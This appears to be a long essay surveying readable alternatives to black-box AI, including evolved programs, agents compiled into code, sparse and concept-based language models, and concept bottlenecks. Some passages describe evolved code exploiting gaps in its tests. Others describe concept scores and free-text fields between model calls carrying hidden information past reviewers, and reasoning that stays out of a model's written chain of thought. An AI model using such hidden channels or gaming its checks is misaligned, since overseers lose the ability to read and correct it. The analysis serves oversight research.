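Unlike Voyager, which stopped improving a program once it worked, *evolutionary code search* keeps going. The system scores many programs, shows a model some of the best, asks for a better one, and adds the result to the collection if it scores well. Some of these programs turn out to be readable, even though this is search in Flint's sense and might be expected to produce a mess. They are written in an ordinary programming language by a model that has learned from code people wrote.

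FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2024), is the best-known early example. One problem was to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three points on a line. FunSearch evolved only a short function that ranked the points. Fixed code then went down the ranking and added each point that didn't form a line with two points already chosen. In eight dimensions, this produced a set of 512 points, up from the previous best of 496.

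While reading a program for a related construction, the researchers noticed a symmetry that they hadn't known about and would probably have missed in a bare list of points. They restricted later searches to constructions with that symmetry and found better ones.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, can change whole programs, not just single functions. Some of its results are easier to understand than others. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. Anyone can confirm this by algebra, but the method is essentially a table of coefficients, which doesn't show why 48 is enough. AlphaEvolve also found a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers about 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. Google preferred this rule to a neural network partly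 because engineers could read and debug it.

A reader may see why an answer works if the program builds it directly, as the ranking function does. But a program that only searches for the answer can be clear and still produce one as puzzling as the radio chips, which also came from a search procedure that was easy to read.

Searches also exploit gaps in the scoring. *Vulcan* (2025) reports on evolved rules for managing a cache, a small, fast memory that has to discard something whenever it fills up. After fifty rounds, several of the rules, including the best scorer, declared 16 bytes of memory for each stored object but used up to 40. Another rule released the same memory twice, an error that can crash a program, but the tests never triggered it. Neither kind of fault appeared when the search could write code only behind a narrow interface, with no direct access to the cache simulator. Restricting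 what evolved code can access seems at least as useful for making it trustworthy as adding more tests.

### One program for a whole family of designs

Quantum optics provides a good example of a model producing designs that people can understand. Physicists often need several photons in a single shared state, which they make by combining sources that each emit a pair of photons. The number of possible arrangements grows so fast with the number of photons that people struggle to design experiments by hand. A computer search can find an arrangement for one state, but a physicist then has to figure out why it works and whether it extends to more photons.

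In *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write a program that produces the arrangement for any size. They explain the idea with polygons. The instructions for a seven-sided polygon list seven lines and seven turns. A program that draws a line and turns left by 360/*N* degrees, *N* times, can draw every regular polygon and shows what they all have in common.

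The GHZ states, a family of quantum states, have the same kind of pattern. Each is a superposition of two cases, one with all the photons in mode 0 (horizontally polarised, for example) and one with all of them in mode 1. One way to make such a state is to arrange an even number of detectors in a ring, with a photon source between each pair of neighbours. Each source that fires sends one photon to the detector on each side of it. The sources alternate around the ring between emitting mode-0 and mode-1 photons. The experimenter keeps only the runs in which each detector receives exactly one photon, which happens when either all the mode-0 sources fire or all the mode-1 sources do. Apart from the photons' modes, nothing records which set fired, so the photons end up in a superposition of both cases.

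The physicist makes the state larger by adding two detectors and two sources. The same argument covers every even number of photons, much as a few lines of reasoning covered every list in Flint's sorting example. In a program, the repeated part is the body of a loop, so a reader can find it quickly.

Arlt and colleagues needed training data for a task that people mostly couldn't do, which was to work out a program from the states its experiments produce. The reverse is easy, because a computer can take a program, build the experiments for three sizes, and simulate the states they produce. The researchers generated random programs, simulated them, and trained a fairly small model, with 133 million parameters, to predict the program from the three states. The training set had 56 million examples and took about 50,000 hours of processor time to produce.

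Before training the model, the researchers chose 20 families of states of known scientific interest as targets. For each family, they gave the trained model the states for four, six and eight photons, sampled between 800 and 2,500 programs over four hours, and simulated the resulting experiments for up to twelve photons.

| Result of the best program | Families |
|---|---|
| Right at every size tested | 6 |
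| Right for the first three sizes, then wrong | 6 |
| Wrong by the third size or earlier | 8 |

People already knew general constructions for four of the six solved families, but the constructions for the other two were new. One of these two families contains states of a chain of spins in which no two neighbours both point up, and the other comes from the Majumdar–Ghosh model of a magnet. For both, the drawings of the experiments show a block that repeats as the number of photons grows.

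The six families that went wrong after the third size did so because three examples never determine a pattern. García-Carrasco and colleagues had the same difficulty with workflows built from too few traces. In one of the six families, Dyck 1, the experiments also contained crystals that contributed nothing to the state. In Thompson's circuit, by contrast, cells that looked useless turned out to matter. People shouldn't assume that a part does something because it appears in the design, and switching it off in a simulation is a quick way to find out.

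The model that wrote the programs is still a black box, but nobody has to trust it because a simulator checks each design using known physics. For the two new families, the simulations only go up to twelve photons. Claims about larger experiments depend on someone reading the program's loop and working out why the pattern continues. The program makes that possible, which is an advance on the radio chips.

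It is less clear how far the method extends. The researchers selected families whose states follow a definite rule as *N* grows, and the best programs still failed on 14 of the 20. They don't know whether all 14 can be solved with the photon sources they allowed. An engineer designing one unusual roof may have no family to generalise from. But many designs, including beams, filters and gear trains, come in a range of sizes. For these, it seems worth asking a model for a program that generates the designs before asking for a single design.

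### Structures that keep generated code readable

Writing a program in Python doesn't guarantee that a person can follow it. Kumar and colleagues gave their learning methods a toolkit of named functions to use in building workflows. On three sets of tasks, the methods instead produced programs that used none of the toolkit and never called a model. These programs, some of them hundreds of steps long, combined text patterns with brute-force search. In Flint's terms, they were mostly glue. Their scores were excellent. In trip planning, one of them was right every time, compared with 21 per cent for a hand-built workflow. Kumar and colleagues nevertheless regard such programs as subverting the goal of interpretability, because the designer had intended the toolkit to be the readable part.

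One remedy is to fix the structure in advance and let the model fill in small pieces. In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) have a model write only functions of 20 to 50 lines, which fit into templates that people have already tested. Every function then goes through a security scan, a syntax check, trial runs and a comparison with known answers. These checks help but don't replace a person reading the code. In one evaluation, the scan for unsafe code was right in only 87.5 per cent of cases, and all its mistakes were unsafe programs that it let through.

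In *What You See Is What It Does* (2025), Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, and Eagon Meng propose a more general structure that divides software into *concepts* and *synchronizations*. A concept is an independent service with one purpose, its own data and a few actions. It never refers to another concept. A synchronization is a short rule that connects concepts by triggering one action when another happens and certain conditions hold.

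The beam firm's software could have one concept for calculations, one for approvals and one for messages. A synchronization might be that when someone changes the load on a beam an engineer has already approved, the software withdraws the approval. In ordinary code, that rule could be spread across the load form, the approval page and the database, but the synchronization keeps it in one place, in nearly the words an engineer would use. A model can also write or repair a concept without seeing the others, because it doesn't depend on them.

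Meng and Jackson tried the pattern on a blogging site that is a standard test application for web software. This showed that the pattern can express ordinary features, but it didn't measure whether reviewers find more mistakes. Because rules can trigger other rules, the combined effect of two hundred of them will probably be hard to understand, even if each one is easy to read.

Readable structure also has to last when someone changes the software. García-Carrasco and colleagues compiled a workflow from the same traces three times and got versions with 20, 15 and 19 steps. All three passed every test, but a reviewer who had approved one would have to review the next from scratch. Storing the approved version and having the model propose small edits to it, as Segerie and Gédéon suggested, is probably better than regenerating the code.

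### How much work moves into code?

Several groups measured this in 2026. Trooskens and colleagues tested their method on invoices and on function calling, which means picking a function and its inputs from a written request. In *Auto*, Jaber and Jaber (2026) describe a system from their company, RightNow AI, that records an agent and replaces its repeated decisions with small programs. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) reports eight months of use at Microsoft, where agents diagnose and repair faults in the Azure cloud network.

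| Source | Work | How well the code did | Model use removed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| García-Carrasco and colleagues | 30 tasks in everyday apps | 30 solved; agent solved 29 | 90% of model calls | 98 times lower cost per run |
| Sabouri and colleagues | 120 data-analysis tasks | 100% correct; agent with written instructions, 97% | 99% of input tokens | Two-thirds of the running time |
| Trooskens and colleagues | 400 function-calling tasks | 96% completed | All calls after compilation | Repays its tokens after about 17 uses |
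| Jaber and Jaber | 300 support tickets | 96.9% agreement with the agent on familiar inputs | Calls for 84% of tickets | 6.4 times lower total cost |
| Malik | Tens of thousands of network incidents a month | Under 5% of repairs were false positives | All calls in 45% of runs | Over 70% lower cost per incident |

The savings are too large to be explained by measurement error. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret, because most of the tasks are easy for current models, and 30 successes against 29 is not a meaningful difference. Accuracy improved most clearly on longer jobs. When Sabouri and colleagues put ten analysis requests into one prompt, the agent with written instructions was right about 23 per cent of the time. It mixed up the instructions and drew charts that nobody had asked for. The compiled programs got everything right. Both systems used Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small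 and no longer new, so a stronger agent would presumably do better, but the compiled version avoids these mix-ups because it doesn't have to follow a long prompt.

Most of the saving comes from removing the agent's loop, in which a model rereads a growing history at every step. To separate this from other causes, García-Carrasco and colleagues had a large general model, instead of a small specialised one, make the few decisions left in their workflows. Each run then cost seven times as much, but still about a twentieth of what the agent cost. They also gave a model all the traces in one prompt and asked for a new program each time. This also solved all 30 tasks, but cost three times as much as the agent.

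Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern over 19 sets of tasks. Workflows written by people, with a fixed order of steps, were right 64 per cent of the time. An agent that chose its own steps with the same tools was right 56 per cent of the time and cost more than twice as much, though it did better on some tasks, including one about working out dates. The researchers then asked a strong coding model to replace individual model calls inside fixed workflows with code. It succeeded with 12 calls, in 7 of the 13 sets of tasks they tried.

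Trooskens and colleagues tested a system on 5,680 scanned invoices. They fixed the order of steps in code but left a model to extract the fields, much as a model still reads the beam brief. This lets people see exactly where the model reads the invoice, but the system found 80 per cent of the key fields, the same as asking the model directly.

Jaber and Jaber tried to measure how much of an agent's work is repetitive enough to compile. They ran each input at least twice, recording 560 steps, and found that 87.1 per cent produced identical outputs every time. Sorting tickets was always repeatable, whereas writing summaries was repeatable only 17.5 per cent of the time. This measure is generous because two matching answers are weak evidence that a third will match, and a model can repeat the same mistake. A repeatable step may also be hard to compile. Extracting fields from text gave the same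 answer every time, but their compiler could not produce programs with that kind of structured output and rejected every attempt.

The most worrying result is that a compiled program can mislabel unfamiliar inputs without crashing or giving a warning. Jaber and Jaber put a *guard* in front of each program to test whether a new input resembles the recorded ones closely enough. If it doesn't, the original agent handles it. They tried this on a stream of support tickets that gained new categories over time. With a loosely set guard, the program mislabelled 48.9 per cent of the tickets it answered. The guard compared the wording of tickets, and a ticket about a new kind of problem can use much the same words as an old one.

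Microsoft's system can move work from a model to code, and back again when conditions change. An agent handles each new kind of incident first. After ten successful runs, at least 90 per cent of them with the same sequence of actions, code can take over most of the procedure, with a model still interpreting or classifying at particular steps. After fifty more successful runs and a human review of the logic, code can replace the remaining model calls too. In one case, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output and the code could no longer read it. The system put a model back into that procedure until it had built up a new record of successful runs.

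By the rule for random tests, fifty clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6 per cent, so the human review matters. The firmware problem was also easy to notice, because the code failed visibly. A change that altered the meaning of a number but not its format might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Malik acknowledges that the savings are observations from one organisation, with no controlled comparison.

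A guard or a later correction may come too late for an action that can't be undone. El Yadouni and Li's compiler adds a step for human input only when the action is irreversible and the traces don't establish which value to use. For example, if it's unclear who should receive a payment, the workflow stops so that a person can specify the recipient.

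## Which kinds of thinking resist being written out?

Most of the decisions that models have turned into code followed a rule that someone could state once they looked for it, but other decisions don't seem to have one, even when the right answer is obvious. A five-year-old can point to the dogs in a photograph and any adult can check her answers, but neither could write instructions for a program to do the same. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell".

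A person's inability to state a rule is weak evidence that there isn't one. English speakers say "a big red ball" and hardly ever "a red big ball". Most of them can't explain why, but a grammar book gives the usual order of adjectives in a line or two. In cases like this, a model or a linguist may find the rule and write it down.

Chess skill may be harder still to write out. In experiments William Chase and Herbert Simon published in 1973, a chess master who looked at a position from a real game for five seconds could put most of the pieces back where they had been. When the pieces were placed at random, he did little better than a beginner. Chase and Simon inferred that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, and Simon estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of them. If that is right, a master can't state her rule for choosing a move because her skill consists of a huge number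 of patterns, each with a small effect on the decision. Someone could perhaps write them all out, but the result might be too long and complicated for anyone to check.

Nobody can reliably tell in advance which kind of difficulty a task has. Leahy doesn't expect a theory of this before someone solves P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science.

### More labour and the Bitter Lesson

In *Constructability*, Segerie and Gédéon ask whether a system must be connectionist, with its abilities lying in the connections of a large network, to perform in a general, human-like way, or whether something more modular and explainable could do as well. They call this "non-connectionism scalability" and treat it as the central uncertainty in their plan. They grant that no one had built a program that mastered Go, or recognised everyday photographs well, without deep learning.

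Their answer is partly that AI could supply far more labour. IBM's Watson, which beat the champions of the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011, took about 100 person-years by their estimate, and Google's codebase took about 600,000. They cite a forecast that an AI developer in 2030 will be able to run enough copies of its model to do 1.8 million years of human work. Plain-code approaches that failed because people write code slowly might then succeed. This is a good argument where labour was the obstacle, but it helps much less with recognising dogs if the obstacle is that nobody knows what code to write.

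Segerie and Gédéon also had to answer *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. This had happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Segerie and Gédéon reply that the lesson requires computing power and search, but not deep learning. A model that proposes thousands of edits to a program, with automatic tests used to choose among them, uses a lot of computing power and search.

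They are right that Sutton's argument doesn't require the result to be a neural network. Evolutionary code search, for example, uses a lot of computing power and produces programs. But Sutton named both search and learning as methods that scale, and he also thought the contents of minds were "irredeemably complex". He wanted researchers to build in only the methods for finding that complexity. If he was right about minds, a search that can write any code will tend to find complicated code, and a search limited to code that reviewers can follow will usually do worse. The demand for readability is therefore the problem for constructability, and their reply doesn't address it.

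Segerie and Gédéon want to write the whole agent in code, which is much harder than writing a formula to reward it. One of their own examples shows how easily this difference gets missed. Researchers once spent two hours writing a formula to reward a simulated robot for doing a backflip, and the result was less elegant than the flip a robot learned from about 900 human judgements. Later, a system called Eureka had a language model write reward formulas, which were short and beat the ones that human experts wrote. But a reward formula only scores the robot's movements, and a neural network still has to learn how to move. A person can read what Eureka rewarded without learning how the robot keeps its balance.

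### What happened to Stockfish

Their best example is the chess program Stockfish, because it shows how far readable code can go at a task that depends on judgement. Its search explores possible sequences of moves, and its evaluation scores each position where the search stops. Stockfish's programmers originally wrote the evaluation by hand, with terms for things like the king's safety and the arrangement of the pawns.

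According to figures that Segerie and Gédéon collected, the chess engine Stockfish's rating rose from 2748 to 3528 between version 1.0 in 2008 and version 10 in 2018, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. By then, no person could compete with it. This is strong evidence that a program can become superhuman through edits that people can read, without growing enormously.

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added an evaluation computed by a small neural network with about ten million weights. It was first released the following month, in Stockfish 12. The network added roughly 80 to 100 Elo points, enough for the new version to score between 61 and 64 per cent against the old one. The program kept the hand-written evaluation for lopsided positions until the developers deleted it in 2023, but the search is still ordinary code.

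The early networks learned from scores that Stockfish had produced by searching several moves ahead with its hand-written evaluation. So the readable program could already work out these judgements, but slowly. In twelve years, the programmers hadn't managed to condense them into rules that the program could apply without searching ahead, but the network could do that.

How much this counts against Segerie and Gédéon depends on the purpose. An engine that gave up 100 rating points to stay readable would lose tournaments, but it would be a far better adviser than any grandmaster, and many uses of AI are more like giving advice than winning a tournament. Still, even in chess, where edits are easy to test, a network took over judging positions. The comparison is also getting old. Someone could now test non-connectionism scalability inexpensively by having a current model write a new evaluation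 in plain code and playing it against Stockfish's network.

### Teaching by example

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, relies on judgement even more. In their published matches, it beat Stockfish while examining about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Segerie and Gédéon are encouraged by an experiment in which people learned some of AlphaZero's knowledge.

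In an experiment described in 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from inferior ones. They kept directions representing concepts that seemed to be missing from human games and that another network could learn from a few example positions. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions. All four did better the second time.

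The experiment had only four players and no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. It is still good evidence that at least part of AlphaZero's knowledge comes in pieces that people can absorb. But the grandmasters learned from examples, much as they learn from each other's games, and nobody had to write down a rule. Segerie and Gédéon acknowledge that someone would still have to code the concepts.

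### A flower made of parts

Segerie and Gédéon also ran a small experiment on perception. They chose one class of photographs, mostly of daisies, from ImageNet, a standard image collection. They divided the flower into a flower head, a leaf and a stem, and the flower head into petals and a central disk. A graph of which features make up which others is called an *ontology*.

Software cut the photographs into segments, and the researchers sorted them by hand because the models they tried made too many mistakes. They then trained a separate small network for each part, using individual segments on a black background. The network for the flower head received only the outputs of the petal and disk networks. A person can therefore see the steps the system takes to arrive at "flower", but each step is still a neural network.

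The whole system was right 76 per cent of the time on a balanced set of photographs, where guessing would score 50 per cent. An ordinary three-layer network scored 92 per cent, so the readable system made three times as many mistakes.

These figures are a little uncertain. The post gives 76 per cent and, in its results, a limit of 1,000 parameters, but a reader's comment quotes it as giving 79 per cent and a limit of 1,000 neurons per network. The notes accompanying the code (joy-void-joy, *Alexplainable*) give 75 per cent and no limit. "Parameters" is probably right, because the post lists the sizes of four of the six networks, which range from 25 to 960 parameters. If it is, the readable system was also larger than the ordinary one, since those four networks alone total 1,970 parameters.

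Most encouragingly, the researchers could replace the petal network with another one, trained from a different random start on slightly different data, with no noticeable loss of accuracy. A good interface should allow this kind of replacement. However, the disk network picked out the wrong things in a test photograph, and pictures of what each network responded to were mostly unintelligible. The disk network's picture, which seemed to show a preference for yellow disks, came closest to making sense.

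A part that has learned the wrong task doesn't necessarily reduce the accuracy of the whole. On the project's Manifund funding page, *Investigating constructability as a safer approach to machine-learning*, Gédéon explained that even a one-layer network can adapt to a faulty part below it. If the "petal" network responds to white edges, for example, the next network can learn to use those edges, and the part will still be labelled "petal" in the diagram. Gédéon suggested connecting the parts with plain code. Fixed code that looks for a disk surrounded by petals can't adapt to a bad petal detector, so the mistake should lower the overall score.

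A funder who commented on the project thought the important step was the first, splitting a large model into several smaller ones, because writing a petal detector in code would achieve little if nobody could split the dangerous systems. Gédéon agreed that most of the loss in accuracy would probably come in those early steps. The project raised no money on Manifund, so its main evidence still comes from one class of flower and a few very small networks. That evidence is too limited to show that perception can't be broken into parts, but it does show that labelling the parts is much easier than making sure the labels are accurate.

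### When a readable model is just as good

Cynthia Rudin thinks people give up on readable models too soon. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and readability. One of her examples was COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. COMPAS can use more than a hundred pieces of information about a person, but a short list of rules was about as accurate on data from Florida. The list predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for anyone else.

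She also gave a general reason to expect such models. A limited amount of data isn't enough to identify a single best model. If a model is right about two-thirds of the time, testing it on 1,000 people measures its accuracy only to within about three percentage points, and many models fall within that range. Rudin calls these near-optimal models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. A larger set is more likely to contain a model people can read.

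This is consistent with Flint's argument that most programs that do a given job are messy, because a search that also rewards simplicity may still find a readable one. Having many possible programs for the same job also makes it harder to explain a black box afterwards. Two models can make the same predictions for different reasons, so an explanation of one may be wrong about the other.

Rudin's argument doesn't guarantee a readable model, and it is weakest where tacit skill matters most. Whether a person will be arrested again depends partly on luck, so no model predicts it very well and many do equally well. Luck hardly affects whether a photograph shows a dog, so the best models can be right nearly every time, and far fewer models can match them.

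A rule about age and number of offences is easy to read because those inputs already mean something to people. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) points out that input features in images or text don't correspond to human concepts by default, so a formula over individual pixels can be fully explicit without explaining anything. Decision trees also have to grow too large for a person to inspect before they can represent arbitrary patterns. A tree twenty yes-or-no questions deep can have more than a million endings.

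Rudin limited her strongest claim to structured data with meaningful features, but her group has also worked on images. They built a network that identifies birds by comparing patches of a photograph, such as the bird's head, with patches from its training examples. Its accuracy was within a few percentage points of that of ordinary networks. A person can see which patches the system matched and how much each match counted, but a neural network still determines how similar the patches are.

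### Reading a program out of a network

When a network can't be replaced, people can try to read what it has learned. For very small networks on exact tasks, they can sometimes recover an entire program. Eric Michaud, Max Tegmark and colleagues showed this in 2024 with networks that read a sequence one item at a time and keep a short internal memory. A network that adds two binary numbers, for instance, only has to store the carry. The researchers looked for the smallest network that could do a task. Then they simplified it, translated its memory into bits or whole numbers, searched for formulas that described how the memory changed at each step, and wrote the result as Python.

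Their method produced working programs for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4, then a leading model, wrote correct programs for 30, and the method solved 13 that GPT-4 couldn't. Neither could solve 19 of the tasks. Current models could presumably write most of these programs unaided, but the experiment is still useful because the method recovered the algorithm from the network itself, without learning from human-written code. However, every task had an exact rule to find, so the experiment gives little evidence about networks that do tasks without one, such as recognising dogs.

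In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore has so few connections that a person might be able to trace them.

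The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote twenty simple tasks, each with a choice between two continuations. For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected parts, that could do the task with every other part fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. When they disabled only a task's circuit, performance on that task collapsed.

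One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether quoted text closes with a single or double quotation mark. An engineer could write its method in two lines of code. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another records which kind it is. Later, a part of the model that retrieves information from earlier text uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal.

Another circuit determines how many square brackets should close a list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a high average indicates that one list is inside another. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting a failure nobody had seen is much better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a tidy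 diagram would be.

Sparse models need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it infeasible to train a leading model this way. A researcher needed about a day for each of the three circuits they studied closely, which they had chosen because they looked simple. As a possible way around the computing requirement, they trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with translations between the two. Changing the type of quotation mark recorded in a sparse model changed which mark the ordinary model wrote. A second edit, about when to end a line with a colon, worked less well.

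A circuit explains one task, and most of the network may be doing something else. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore examined single weights. They switched off one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short Python function to predict those places. They accepted a function only if it also worked reliably on new text. Functions passed this test for 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6 per cent in another. In two ordinary models, the figures were 1.5 and 0.4 per cent.

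Sparse training clearly helps, and the weights with larger effects were easier to explain. But about 85 per cent of the working weights in the better model still had no reliable short explanation. Even a successful explanation shows only where a weight matters, not what it does there. Some of the unexplained weights may need longer explanations, or may make sense only in groups.

### A language model with named concepts

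Guide Labs, a company that builds models for people to inspect, works with much larger models but settles for a less complete understanding of them. Its Steerling-8B has eight billion parameters, and *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

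The company first built a list of more than 33,000 concepts, each with a name and a description, and trained software to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. Most of Steerling-8B's layers are those of an ordinary network. Just before the model outputs a word, a module splits its internal state into three parts: the named concepts, about 100,000 further concepts that the model learned in training without being given them, and a residual that neither set captures. The score for each possible word is the exact sum of the contributions from all three parts.

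Suppose the score for "fracture" is 10. A concept about bone injuries might contribute 4, other named concepts 3, discovered concepts 2 and the residual 1. A reader can see that removing the bone injury concept at this point would lower the score to 6. Because the model uses at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts at a time, the list is short enough to look through.

Guide Labs reports that 87.6 per cent of the base model's scores comes from concepts. The measure counts discovered concepts as explained, even though somebody still has to work out what each one means. In the example above, the figure would be 90 per cent, although named concepts supply only 70. Some of the names also fit loosely. An AI judge rated the match between the named concepts and the words they favour at an average of 3.77 out of 5.

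The most interesting part for this question is the residual, a channel that has no interpretation. Removing it would have raised the score for concepts to 100 per cent, but when the researchers tried this on a smaller model, it harmed performance too much, so they kept the residual. Even with more than 130,000 concepts available, the model did better with it. Julius Adebayo, the company's chief executive, says in *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, updated 2026) that Steerling-8B shows "capability and understanding are not at odds". That claim is a bit strong, given how much performance suffered when his team removed the residual.

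The overall penalty is still far smaller than for sparse models. The base model averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, while six models of similar size, released between 2023 and 2025, averaged between 48.2 and 67.3. Those six were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The version that follows instructions compares less well, averaging 33.6 per cent on six benchmarks against a mean of about 45 for five similar models.

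A fairer test is to train the same model with and without the concept module. Madsen and colleagues did this with small models over a thousandfold range of computing power, and found that the module made them slightly worse, by an amount that didn't grow with scale. Steerling-8B's error was close to what this trend predicted, but slightly higher. This is good evidence that naming concepts needn't make a model much weaker, at least up to Steerling-8B's size.

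This doesn't mean that people can read the model's thinking. The module shows that a concept about bone injuries affected the next word, but the billions of weights that determined the concept's relevance are as opaque as in any other model. A concept can also carry information that its name leaves out. Madsen and colleagues explicitly don't claim that people can understand the whole model. In Flint's terms, they have given the last step a helpful story but left nearly all the glue in the earlier layers.

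This may be why editing the concepts doesn't reliably correct the model's judgement. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Steerling-8B 400 medical cases, and it recognised the danger in 51 of the 144 that described one. On the cases that doctors had written for the test, the researchers then adjusted the twenty concepts most closely associated with each kind of danger. Surprisingly, the best of their main settings switched these concepts off. It corrected 17 of the 85 dangers that the model had missed, but made it miss 25 of the 47 it had caught. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and made it miss 29, so choosing the concepts carefully made no detectable difference.

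Adebayo reports a better result on a different problem, where suppressing concepts reduced harmful outputs from 80 to 29 per cent. Both results could easily be right. A model may only need to stop producing certain kinds of text to avoid a harmful subject, and suppressing a concept is a convenient way to make it do that. But it has to combine several facts correctly to notice that two drugs are dangerous together, and Steerling-8B does that before it reaches the concepts that people can read.

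## Can the thinking that matters escape the readable parts?

A readable part helps a checker only if it carries the information that determines the result. In Steerling-8B, the model that links its words to named concepts, much of the medical judgement seems to happen before the model reaches those concepts. Information can also bypass readable parts in ways that are harder to notice, by travelling inside the values that one part passes to another or by staying out of the text that a model writes while it works. Harm can also come from combining parts that are each harmless alone.

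### Extra information in a concept score

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Pang Wei Koh and colleagues studied systems made of two networks. The first takes an image and scores a list of concepts chosen by people, such as whether a knee X-ray shows bone spurs. The second makes the final prediction from those scores alone. A doctor who sees a wrong score can correct it to update the prediction.

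The scores can carry more information than their names suggest, a problem called *concept leakage*. Suppose a system has to distinguish robins from bullfinches, and its only concept is "red breast". Both birds have one, so a score that reflected only that concept couldn't separate them. But the first network might give robins 0.98 and bullfinches 0.92, and the second might classify anything above 0.95 as a robin. A person reading the scores would take both to mean that the bird has a red breast, and would have no reason to object.

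Ordinary training encourages this. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gives to the right answer. If both birds score 0.98, the average concept penalty is 0.020, but the second network can do no better than give each species a probability of 0.5, for a species penalty of 0.693. Lowering the bullfinches' score to 0.92 raises the concept penalty to 0.052 but cuts the species penalty almost to zero. If the two penalties have equal weight, the reduction in the species penalty is about 22 times the increase in the concept penalty.

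The doctor also becomes less able to correct the system. If a bullfinch has a score of 0.92 for "red breast" and someone raises it to 1 because the breast is certainly red, the system will wrongly classify the bird as a robin, even though the correction was accurate.

Leakage can occur even when the networks are trained separately. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed this in 2021 with handwritten digits. They used scores for just two concepts, whether a digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, to predict whether other digits were odd or even. The concepts contain no useful information about a 7 or an 8, yet the predictions were well above chance. Some digits look slightly more like a 4 than others, and the second network can use these differences.

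The simplest fix is to round each score to yes or no. A score between 0.500 and 0.999, written to three decimal places, has 500 possible values that all mean "yes", enough to carry about nine extra bits (answers to yes-or-no questions). Rounding removes those bits. But if the two networks still train together, they could use the rounded scores as a code. Eight rounded concepts have 256 possible patterns, enough to give each of 200 bird species its own.

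A stronger fix is to train the first network only on the correct concept labels and the second only on labels that people supplied, so that neither can adapt to the other. Koh and colleagues tried this on photographs of 200 bird species. The separately trained networks were right about 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent when the networks trained together and about 82 per cent for an ordinary network. Some of the four-point gap between separate and joint training is probably due to leakage, though joint training can also improve accuracy without leakage.

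That loss can be useful to the designer. If a system can't tell robins from bullfinches, she can see that its list needs another concept, perhaps beak shape, whereas leakage hides the omission. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marton Havasi, Sonali Parbhoo and Finale Doshi-Velez, 2022) traces leakage partly to incomplete lists and partly to networks that score related concepts as if they were unrelated. It proposes using yes-or-no concepts, scoring each concept in light of the others, and adding a separate channel for whatever the list leaves out. That channel is still opaque, but people know where it is, as they do with Steerling-8B's residual.

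*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Enrico Parisini and colleagues, 2025) proposed measures of leakage and found that they predicted how well a system responds when people correct its concepts. These measures seem more useful than accuracy for judging a bottleneck, because leakage improves accuracy.

The interfaces between model calls have the same weakness in principle. When the beam engineer's model chooses the supports from four options, its answer can carry at most two bits. A ten-word comment with a thousand possible words in each position could carry about a hundred bits. Nothing in her system rewards one call for sending hidden messages to another, so the risk is lower than in a jointly trained network. If somebody later trains all the calls together to raise the overall score, the free-text fields are the first place to look for hidden messages.

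### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A language model's written reasoning, called its *chain of thought*, used to be informative partly because models needed it. Most models run a fixed number of layers between one token and the next, which limits how many steps they can take in sequence before writing something. To take more steps, a model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. A model that can do more between tokens needs to write down less of its reasoning.

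The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has measured how quickly this is changing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee models are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

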